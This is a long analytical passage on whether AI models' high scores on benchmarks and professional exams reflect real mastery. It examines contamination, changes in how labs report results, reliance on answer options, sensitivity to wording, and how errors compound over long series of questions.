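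ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests and normally uses a contest score. On that score, the ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups. Dong and colleagues then re-marked the same attempts as pass or fail, where passing meant matching the median human contestant. All ten models tied under this marking, although nearly half of all attempts had beaten the median contestant.

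They also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with four models and three attempts per task. Three models tied on passes. But in one task that all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5's typical solution made the program 10.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. With only three attempts per task, the results are good evidence of large differences on particular tasks, but not of which model is best overall.

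Raising the pass mark does not solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the winner of each ALE-Bench contest, the newest models separated into two groups, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every task. A single pass mark distinguishes models only within a narrow band of ability. The researchers instead propose credit that keeps rising above the human standard, up to a limit. For a quantity J, such as speed, the score is

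s = ln(J / J₀) / ln(J₁ / J₀),

where J₀ is a baseline and J₁ the reference solution. They set negative values to 0 and cap the score at 3. Matching the reference earns 1, and beating it earns more.

This remedy requires something to measure beyond right and wrong. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks had such a quantity, and a multiple-choice exam has none, because each answer is either right or wrong. Graders can give partial credit in the written part of CFA Level III, but once an answer earns every point in the rubric, improving it doesn't raise the score. Tests of professional work could measure further improvement, for example by scoring how close a valuation comes to the best available one.

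### When laboratories stop reporting a test

Laboratories' choices about which results to publish also affect the record of progress. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for scores from GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. None of the four developers still reported MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. The developer of the Indian model Sarvam-105B did, with scores of 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. Readers therefore cannot compare those scores with published figures for the other four models.

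Dropping a test on which every model scores near the maximum is reasonable, but it ends the series of comparable scores. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, from seven laboratories. Only about a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous flagship model. Results counted as comparable if they used the same benchmark, version, selection of tasks and testing software.

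The old tests made progress look slower, and their replacements can make it look faster. Developers tend to adopt a new benchmark while scores are low and report it through the middle of the range, where a given improvement in ability adds the most percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, the leading pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If developers stop reporting each test as scores approach its ceiling and switch to one with low scores, readers see one rapid gain after another. They also lose the chance to notice if a new model is worse at something its predecessor did well.

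A missing score can have many explanations other than saturation. Agarwal and Jain note that a developer may not have run the test, may have kept the result private or left it out for strategic reasons, or may have considered the test irrelevant to the model. Developers may also stop using a test because it is flawed. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), then withdrew that recommendation after finding the broken tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records.

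Evidence of saturation has to come from several strong models' scores on the same questions. Patel and colleagues could measure the gains from ChatGPT to GPT-5 because they tested the old models on the new exam papers instead of relying on the results each developer had chosen to publish.

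## Whether high scores come from having seen the questions

The exam papers in the CFA study were probably new to the oldest models but not necessarily to the newest. Patel and colleagues used practice packs from 2024 for Level I and 2025 for Level II. Their version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and the six reasoning models date from May to November 2025. The questions may have been in the reasoning models' training data, so part of the rise in scores could come from memorization.

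Researchers use the word "contamination" for the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The word often covers quite different things, some of which weaken a claim of mastery far more than others.

### What a model may have learned from

Verbatim leakage occurs when the training data contain the exam question and its answer. A model that had memorised the Modigliani–Miller question could choose option C without knowing any finance. GPT-5 chose B, so it evidently did not recall the answer key for that question. Verbatim leakage directly undermines a claim of mastery, because a score on leaked questions does not show how the model would do on the many others the examiners could have asked.

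Leakage can also be indirect, as when a candidate describes a question on a forum or a tutor publishes a reworded version with a solution. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, solution fragments and discussions can stay in the training data after developers have deleted the exact copies. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), the usual check for shared runs of words misses such material.

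The damage from indirect leakage depends on what the model learns. It may learn the rule from a discussion of why an answer is right, but little more than the answer from a reworded copy of the question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded duplicates of benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 points. Accuracy on a control benchmark did not change, so the gain does not show mastery of multi-step reasoning.

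Models also learn from past papers and question banks that contain none of the questions in the test. Human candidates prepare in the same way, and a practice question with a good explanation teaches the rule behind it. Practice questions and official handbooks helped the Gemma model in Hwang and colleagues' study pass reactor exams it had previously failed. Some of that improvement probably came from learning reactor engineering, and some may have come from learning exam technique. Such practice undermines a claim of mastery only if the model picks up habits that work on one exam's questions but not elsewhere.

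Finally, a model may have been trained on the textbooks, statutes and standards in the syllabus. It has then seen the answers only in the sense that every well-prepared candidate has. People master codified knowledge by studying this material, so training on it does not count against the claim that models have mastered that knowledge.

### How researchers check for contamination

The simplest check is to test the model on an exam first published after its developers collected the training data. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) argues that this date normally applies only to pre-training, the long first stage, and that developers may add newer material afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so its developers could have included problems from the July 2025 International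 Physics Olympiad. An exam held after the model's release avoids this problem.

Even a new exam can contain problems similar to older ones. Anand (2026) mentions in *How Much Is Left Matters* that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the mathematics competition took place. A new exam may also be easier or harder than earlier ones, which can hide a fall in scores or create one.

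Researchers who cannot wait for the next sitting can write parallel items, which test the same rules as the old questions on different facts, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the new set. The two sets are hard to match, because leakage may still help the model on a new question that is too close to the old one, while a question that is too far from it may test something else. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a set of 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, on which models score far lower than on the familiar versions. That suggests the models had adapted to the original tasks, unless the changes also made the tasks harder.

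Researchers can also test directly whether a model has memorized the questions. They give it the first part of each question, say 60% of the words, as plain text and let it continue. If the continuation matches the missing words exactly, the model has probably seen the question. An earlier study that Anand cites used this test and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the missing words for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500.

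Anand used seven open models to measure how often the test gives false alarms. When the models saw 80% of each problem, they exactly completed 6.2% of the problems in AIME 2026, a contest held after all seven were released. The missing part was often just a stock request such as "Find m+n." When the models saw 60% or less of each problem, exact matching produced no false alarms, but a looser measure that accepts near matches did.

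The completion test also misses contamination, since a model may have learned from a question it cannot recite. Two models DeepSeek built from the Qwen2.5-Math models showed almost no recall of MATH-500, although they may have kept some of the benefit of the original models' exposure to it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on test questions and then applied reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the completion test ranked a leaked question above a clean one only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

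A last approach compares a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) tested models on 7,485 questions from exams held between 2019 and 2024, supplied by the institute that sets them. Three open models had cutoffs between the spring and autumn exams of 2024. These models scored 0.1 to 0.9 points lower on the autumn version than on the spring one for the exam that students take after their second year, and 1.0 to 3.4 points lower for the fifth-year exam. But GPT-5.4, whose cutoff of August 2025 came well after both versions, also scored 3.8 points lower on the autumn fifth-year exam, so that version was probably just harder.

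The fall on the fifth-year exam could easily have been mistaken for a sign of memorisation without GPT-5.4 and other models with late cutoffs as a control. The comparison is still imprecise, because the confidence intervals allow for a true fall of about 4 to 10 points, depending on the model and exam. The comparison also cannot detect paraphrases that reached the training data from other sources. This remains possible despite limited access to the official questions, since earlier researchers had obtained questions from these exams through educational platforms.

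### Scores on fresh professional exams

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested recent models on a professional exam dated after their training cutoff, and on older exam papers for comparison. The changes in the table are based on unrounded scores.

| Fresh exam | Questions | Model (stated cutoff) | Older papers | Fresh paper | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese medical licensing, 2026 | 400 | DeepSeek V3.2 (released December 2025) | 95.6% | 95.0% | −0.6 |
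| Japanese medical licensing, 2025 | 400 | GPT-5 (September 2024) | 96.4% | 96.3% | −0.2 |
| | | Grok 4 (November 2024) | 95.2% | 96.0% | +0.8 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro (January 2025) | 98.0% | 96.5% | −1.5 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.1 (March 2025) | 95.9% | 96.3% | +0.3 |
| Japanese laboratory technicians, 2025 | 200 | GPT-5 | 93.9% | 91.5% | −2.4 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 90.7% | −1.8 |
| Actuarial exams, May 2026 | About 480 | GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 94.5% | +1.3 |
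| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 95.7% | +1.2 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 79.9% | −1.3 |

The ten changes average a fall of 0.4 points. Each has a margin of error of roughly two to four points, so none is clear evidence of a fall or rise.

The 2026 medical results come from Enda and colleagues. DeepSeek V3.2, which came out before that exam, did worse on the exams from 2018 to 2022, with 88.7%, although those questions had been public for much longer. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, compared four models' results on the 2025 medical exam with those on the 2019 exam. They reason that the models cannot have seen the 2025 questions because the Japanese health ministry published them on 28 April 2025, after all four models' cutoffs. But all four came out in July or August, so later training could have included the questions.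 The 2025 exam also had more questions that students found easy than the 2019 exam did. Reweighting the 2025 results to match the 2019 mix of easy, moderate and difficult questions changes little. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls by 1.7 points, and the other three models move by less than half a point.

*Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, which covers the exam for laboratory technicians, reports the largest falls in scores. There were only 200 new questions, so a fall of two percentage points means four more wrong answers.

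*INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) compared questions from the May 2026 sitting of the actuarial exams with more than 9,000 earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months before that sitting, so it too faced questions it cannot have trained on. The researchers also searched the web for phrases from a sample of questions and found that only 34 of these questions were easy to find online. GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 points higher on those 34 than on the rest, a difference of about one question, and the other two models scored slightly lower on them.

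Lower-scoring models are also informative, because memorized answers could still raise their scores. *XLaw-JP-27B* reports results for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on the short-answer part of the Japanese bar exam. The model averaged 83.4 of 175 points on the papers from 2019 to 2023 and scored 88 on the 2026 paper, below the pass mark of 99. The older papers and their answer keys had been online for years, yet the model got fewer than half the points on them, so publication alone is evidently not enough for a model to learn the answers.

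Other results also suggest that high scores don't come mainly from having seen the questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline in scores on the 2025 and 2026 exams, and GPT-5.2 scored 94.8% on the January 2026 Spanish exams in the study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of occupational knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources postdated their training cutoffs as on older ones. This is weak evidence about the newest models, because GPT-5.4 had only three such questions.

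### Training on the test task

A model can prepare for an exam's format without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, developers may add question-and-answer examples to the training data or choose the data mix that produces the best benchmark scores. The researchers do not regard this as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. Organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

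To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and modelled each score as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

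The researchers then gave every model the same practice before the test, as Hardt recommends. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Rankings on MMLU changed by an average of 4.8 places and by as many as 16.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the practice questions taught the older models facts they lacked, which this result alone could not rule out. Researchers usually score the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method, but a large one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. When they scored MMLU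 by the probability of each answer, the newer models' advantage disappeared. If newer models had memorised MMLU's questions, they should have kept at least some of their lead under that method, and leakage of MMLU would not explain the change on ARC and HellaSwag.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models scored higher on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, "and not because they necessarily 'know more'". But their comparison holds computation constant, and larger models still did better after the adjustment. Some older models had scored no better than chance because they could not handle lettered options, and practice brought out knowledge that the format had hidden. Training on the test task can therefore inflate a score, but it can also make the score a better measure of knowledge. The models are also old and small by current standards,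 so the 7 points do not estimate the effect on a model that scores 97% on a CFA paper.

### How much contamination can explain

Near-perfect scores are hard to explain by leakage alone. Suppose that a share c of an exam's questions has leaked and that the model gets all of them right from memory. If its total score is s, its score on the remaining questions is

(s − c) / (1 − c).

Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on CFA Level I. If half the questions had leaked and it answered all of those correctly, it must have answered 95.2% of the others correctly. Its score on the others could be as low as 80% only if at least 88% of the questions had leaked. Without any leaks, its score on the whole exam could have been lower than its score on the unleaked questions if the leaked ones were harder, perhaps because candidates mostly discuss hard questions online.

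*From Small to Large* allows a rough estimate of how much leakage raises scores on medical questions. It gave twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. Models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. If leakage caused all of that difference, it would add about two points (a quarter of 7.4) to the score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions. Reconstruction is an imperfect test of whether a model has seen a question, because a capable model can sometimes infer the question from four distinctive options, and a model may be unable to reconstruct a question it has seen.

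Together with the results on fresh exams, this suggests that leaked questions explain at most a few points of the leading models' scores. For the CFA papers, this is an inference by analogy, because those papers were not fresh for the reasoning models. It also may not hold for future models, because *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some recent base models reproduce whole benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Even a few points matter for a claim of mastery. If Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 95% on new Level I questions, it would make about 27 errors in 540 questions instead of 13.

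A new exam rules out leaked answers, but a model may still be familiar with the exam's style. Licensing bodies keep their exams stable so that candidates in different years face the same standard. The Japanese medical exam has had the same structure since 2018, according to Liu and colleagues. The actuarial benchmark was cut from more than 100,000 questions to 12,050, partly because many past questions were so similar. A model trained on years of such papers has already learned from topics, phrasing and traps like those in the next one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that training on reworded duplicates of benchmark questions also raised accuracy on unseen questions from the same benchmark. A new sitting of the same exam would not reveal such a gain, because it keeps the same style.

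## Whether models rely on the answer options and on familiar wording

A new exam avoids the problem of leaked answers, but if it is multiple-choice, the right answer is still among the options, and picking it out can take less knowledge than producing it. Each question is also worded in only one way, whereas mastery means answering correctly however the question is worded. Researchers have tested for both weaknesses with changes such as removing the options, adding irrelevant text or rewording the whole question. If a model's score then falls, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have failed to use knowledge it has, or the changed questions may be harder.

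### Choosing an option without knowing the answer

Eliminating wrong options improves on blind guessing. A candidate who cannot price a bond may still see that one of three options exceeds the sum of all the bond's future payments, which is impossible at positive interest rates. Guessing between the remaining two gives an even chance of being right.

However, elimination explains little of a near-perfect score. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on CFA Level I. If it could always rule out one wrong option, the estimate of how much it knew would fall only from about 96% to about 95% (0.952 + 0.048/2 = 0.976). A model that knew 80% of the material would need to get 88% of the remaining questions right to reach the same score, which it could do only with clues that point to the answer itself.

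Badly written questions contain such clues. Writers have to make the right option defensible, so they add conditions and exceptions, which often makes it the longest. Words like "always" and "never" are more common in wrong options, because a single counterexample makes such a statement false. Writers can also give the answer away by changing one element of it at a time to create the wrong options. If the right answer is "5%, paid yearly", the wrong ones might be "6%, paid yearly" and "5%, paid monthly". The right answer is then the only option that shares an element with both of the others, so a candidate can find it without reading the question.

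The simplest clues were of little use in the Spanish specialty exams, but language models can pick up subtler ones. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, in one case by 33 percentage points. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain this. The models could sometimes infer the likely question from the options, which takes some knowledge of the subject. A model that scores well without the questions may therefore know the subject, but part of its score on the full test may still come from something the examiners did not intend to test.

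### Replacing the options with free answers

To stop models from relying on the answer options, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* and had models answer in their own words. A second language model then checked whether each answer matched a reference answer. This is easier than marking without a key, because the marker only has to recognise whether two phrases mean the same thing.

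Chandak and colleagues compared answer matching with human marking on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The marks from answer matching agreed with the human marks about as well as the human markers agreed with one another, even when a small recent model did the matching. Multiple-choice scores agreed with the human marks much less well, and several models' rankings changed considerably when they had to write their own answers.

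A model can score lower without options even when it has the knowledge, because the options show what kind of answer the examiner wants. A doctor asked for the next step with an injured patient might reasonably answer "order a scan" or "call a surgeon", but only one of these will match the reference answer. Researchers also have to leave out questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is most accurate?", so the remaining questions may not represent the whole exam.

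The CFA exams provide some evidence that the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, does not depend on answer options. It did better on the written part of Level III than on the multiple-choice part, although the two parts used different questions and an AI marker graded the written answers.

### "None of the other answers"

Another approach is to remove the correct answer from the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and kept 68 in which the new option was right. A model that relies on medical knowledge should rule out the remaining options and choose the new one, whereas a model that merely picks the most familiar-looking option will choose a wrong one.

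All six models did worse on the changed questions. Out of 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 6 fewer right (a fall of 8.8 percentage points), o3-mini 11 fewer (16.2 points) and Llama 3.3 70B 26 fewer (38.2 points). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had falls between those of o3-mini and Llama. With so few questions, DeepSeek-R1's fall could be partly luck. Even if it lost six questions and gained none, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time.

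The main objection is that the change makes the questions harder for people too. An original MedQA question might ask for the most likely diagnosis, so a candidate only has to compare the four options. In the changed version, the candidate must also decide whether any of the three remaining diagnoses is good enough, and the second most likely diagnosis may look reasonable once the best one is removed. Research on human exams has generally found that "none of the above" makes questions harder when it is the right answer. Bedi and colleagues reported no human scores on the changed questions, so nobody can tell how much of a 38-point fall would also have occurred among doctors.

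The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all six answered the same changed questions. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which suggests that working through a case makes models rely less on a familiar answer option. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to how much current models' scores would fall.

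### Answers that turn on one word

Newer models still make mistakes because of how a question is worded. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software teams. Scrum is a convenient case of codified knowledge because its rules are in one short official guide. All three models passed the 85% mark, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 97.5% with its best prompt.

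Some of their errors appeared under every prompt. In one statement, the Product Owner, who decides what the team should build, was described as the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders such as customers. The answer key marks this false because the 2020 guide gives that responsibility to the whole team. Many people in the software industry would call it true, and all three models did so even when the prompt told them to justify their answers from the guide. Their answers seem to have followed common usage rather than the written rule, which is a real fault in an exam on written rules.

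Another question was about when a team should refine the items on its list of future work. The models chose "During the Sprint, if they have not been refined in the previous Sprints" (a Sprint is a short, fixed period of work). The first half is fine, but the condition makes the option wrong because teams refine items whenever they need to. Vilar and colleagues suggest that the models accept an option when its opening matches the guide and give too little weight to the condition that follows.

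A third case is weaker evidence against the models. They answered "true" to a statement that the list of future work "might" commit to a goal, which is marked false in the answer key because the commitment is compulsory. Vilar and colleagues treat this answer as a failure of logical precision, but in ordinary logic, whatever must happen also might happen. To earn the mark, a candidate needs to know how examiners use "might", which is knowledge of test patterns more than of Scrum. On another question, all three models chose an answer that the guide supports, and Vilar and colleagues accept that the question was ambiguous.

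Question format may also matter. On a balanced sample, average accuracy was about 94.5% on ordinary multiple-choice questions, 88.2% on questions with several right options and 87.5% on true/false questions. The true/false figure is low for a format where a blind guess succeeds half the time. Corrected for guessing, it would correspond to knowing 75% of the answers. But the sample had only 32 questions of each format, so the gap between the highest and lowest figures is little more than two questions.

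### A red herring in economics problems

Cases at work include irrelevant details, and someone who has mastered a rule should be able to ignore them. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on topics such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining. Each problem has one verifiable answer, such as a number or a formula, and a full worked solution. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data.

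Every problem has a clean version and one with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. The passage typically adds 37 words to a problem of 226. Half the prompts also asked for a complete explanation. This makes four versions of each problem, and 38 models answered each version five times. Since each problem appears with and without the passage, differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the result.

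| Prompt | Clean version | With red herring | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | 13.1 |

Scores fell by 12.3 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 18. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by only 0.2 points. Another language model, Grok 4.3, marked most of the answers, but lenient or confused marking probably doesn't explain the fall, because scores fell by 21 points on the answers that a fixed rule could mark.

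Asking the models for an explanation raised accuracy but did not reduce the harm from the red herring. The final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often with the red herring as without it. The models made a mistake in the economics and then reasoned consistently from it, so a reader who checked only whether the explanation was consistent would miss most of these errors.

Akimitsu concludes that "reasoning ability confers no protection". Models that reason by default lost 11.4 percentage points and the five models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. The reasoning models started from a higher score and lost 17% of their right answers, while the others lost 31%. With only five models in the non-reasoning group, there is too little data to tell whether reasoning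 helps.

The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Akimitsu had the models rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 in separate conversations, without solving it, but did not ask how sure they were of their answers. They rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Evidently the red herring did not make the models rate the problems as harder, but this does not establish that it made them more confident.

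Akimitsu also reports that the red herring lowered accuracy most on problems the models rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the easiest-rated quarter and by 6.1 on the hardest-rated. This is partly because, in 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest-rated quarter, the model never solved the clean version in ten attempts, so its accuracy could not fall any further. Without such pairs, the pattern is weaker and no longer significant at the 5% level.

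A model that solves the clean problem but fails the version with the red herring has the economics knowledge it needs but doesn't apply it correctly. However, a passage written to look relevant might mislead students too, and the experiment tested only models. The problems were hard for these models, which averaged 58.7% on the clean versions. Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate model overall, was among those the red herring affected least. The 12-point average may therefore overstate the effect on a model that handles the underlying material easily.

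### Rewording the same question

A red herring adds something to the question. Rewording should add nothing, so it is a cleaner test of whether a model depends on one way of asking. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured what share of equivalent wordings of a question a model answers correctly. They call this share the question's accessibility, A. If a model faces k wordings drawn at random, its chances on that question are

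chance that all k answers are right = A^k,

chance that at least one is right = 1 − (1 − A)^k.

Averaging these values over all the questions can distinguish models that have the same ordinary score. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly in every wording and always gets the rest wrong, while another answers every question correctly in 80% of its wordings. Both average 80%. Over five wordings of a randomly chosen question, the first model gets all five right 80% of the time. The second does so only 33% of the time, but it almost always gets at least one right.

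Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models, most of them small or not set to reason at length, on six benchmarks. On MMLU, the median model's success depended on the wording for 37% of the questions. The figure was between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of software tool use.

Those shares probably include some faulty rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and other language models checked that the meaning had stayed the same. People who reviewed a sample from three of the benchmarks agreed with the check about 97–98% of the time. If 2–3% of the accepted rewordings changed the meaning, then with seven rewordings per question, 13–20% of the questions would have at least one faulty version. Not every faulty version would change a model's result, and the sample did not include MMLU, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

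A model can also answer the same wording differently on different attempts. To separate this from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks and took five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, one answer was right and the other wrong more often when the two answers were to different wordings than when they were to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on a set of questions about common misconceptions, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. In the remaining combination, Llama 3.1 8B got only about 1% of the questions right, so there were very few correct answers for the wording to affect.

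The four models in this controlled test were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and two open models with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). None is close to the best models of late 2026, so the test shows that wording has its own effect but does not measure how large that effect is today. Longer reasoning did not remove the problem in the models where the researchers tried it. When they turned on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, the share of MMLU questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by only three.

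Sensitivity to wording does not by itself show that a model has memorised the original question. For 11.3% of the MMLU questions, the median model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most rewordings. In some of these reversals, models failed the original wording but passed most rewordings, which memorised answers cannot explain.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind has built a benchmark around the same concern, using questions that most people find easy, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a first question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The model attempts each question four times and passes the family only if all 16 answers are correct.

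The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, and passed 85.8% of the families on average when every answer had to be right. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. The weakest model passed 18.6%.

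These figures make the leading models look less reliable than they would on a random set of easy questions, because the researchers selected questions that models had failed. A first question entered the benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Without that rule, many questions would have been too easy to show differences between the models.

Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, below the top five models. If a person's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since a person who understands one question in a family will usually get the others right. The benchmark therefore shows that models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people.

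Humanity's First Exam also has limited bearing on codified knowledge. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of the wrong answers. A model that makes such errors may still know the tax code well. The exam's scoring method is more useful here than its scores, because the same method would work for questions about accounting rules.

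### Why 99% accuracy leads to errors in a long series

If a model answers each new question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n questions right in a row is p^n. At 99% accuracy, that chance is 90% for ten questions, 50% for 69, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. To have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake, a model needs an accuracy of about 99.95%.

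By the same calculation, Gemini 3.0 Pro, with an accuracy of 97.6%, has roughly a 1% chance of answering all 180 questions on a CFA Level I paper correctly. Candidates can make some errors and still pass the exam, but a single error may be enough to ruin work in which each step depends on the one before. Rojas points out that a model with an accuracy of 96–98% can fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97%, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at the 23rd step.

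The formula is too pessimistic when the questions are closely related. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the Humanity's First Exam questions correctly on a single attempt. If its errors were independent, it would pass 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families, but it passed 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. Someone who asks one kind of question all day may see no errors or many. Someone whose questions vary widely benefits less from this concentration, because each new question may be of a kind that the model handles badly.

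Repeating a question will not always expose such an error. In the Scrum study, a model's total score varied by at most 1.6 points across five runs with the same prompt, and some wrong answers persisted across models and prompts. A user who asked about the Product Owner five times could get the same wrong answer each time and reasonably think it correct.

### Distinguishing missing knowledge from unreliable use

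When a model repeatedly fails a sound question, however it is asked, the most likely explanation is missing knowledge. The Scrum question about stakeholders is the closest example, since all three models failed it under all three prompts, but they may have known the rule and given it less weight than common usage. In about a fifth of the model-problem pairs in Akimitsu's experiment, the model gave no right answer in ten attempts at the clean version. Those models lacked either the knowledge of economics or the ability to complete the calculation, and the scores cannot show which.

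The rewording study is the best evidence of unreliable use of knowledge, because the same model answered the same question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Humanity's First Exam gives similar evidence for visual and other simple tasks. The red herring experiment is probably also evidence of this, although some of the drop in accuracy may be because the questions became harder. Until people have tried the changed MedQA questions, the drops in that study are best attributed mostly to harder questions, though the differences between models are some evidence that the weaker ones relied on a familiar option.

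If a model has the knowledge but uses it unreliably, that counts against mastery. None of these experiments reworded the CFA papers, so it is unknown how much this problem affects the best models on that syllabus. If a model had to answer a question correctly in every wording, including the original, to get credit, its score could only stay the same or fall. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 97.6% on those 540 questions is therefore the most it could score by that standard, apart from the effect of any faulty answer keys.

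## Whether the knowledge covers the whole syllabus and every jurisdiction

An average score does not show whether a model's errors are concentrated in one topic, which may mean that the model does not know that topic. In the CFA study's Level II mock exams, a small topic has 12 of the 176 questions. A model that guessed on all 12 and answered 97% of the others correctly would still score about 93%, close to the best score in the study.

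The pass rule's topic minimums are meant to catch such a model, but they are a weak check on topics with few questions. On a topic with 12 three-option questions, a model guessing at random would reach the 50% minimum about 18% of the time.

### Where the CFA errors cluster

Patel and colleagues list each model's multiple-choice errors by topic. The table uses the results with step-by-step prompting and shows the two topics with the most striking clusters of errors separately from the other topics at their respective levels.

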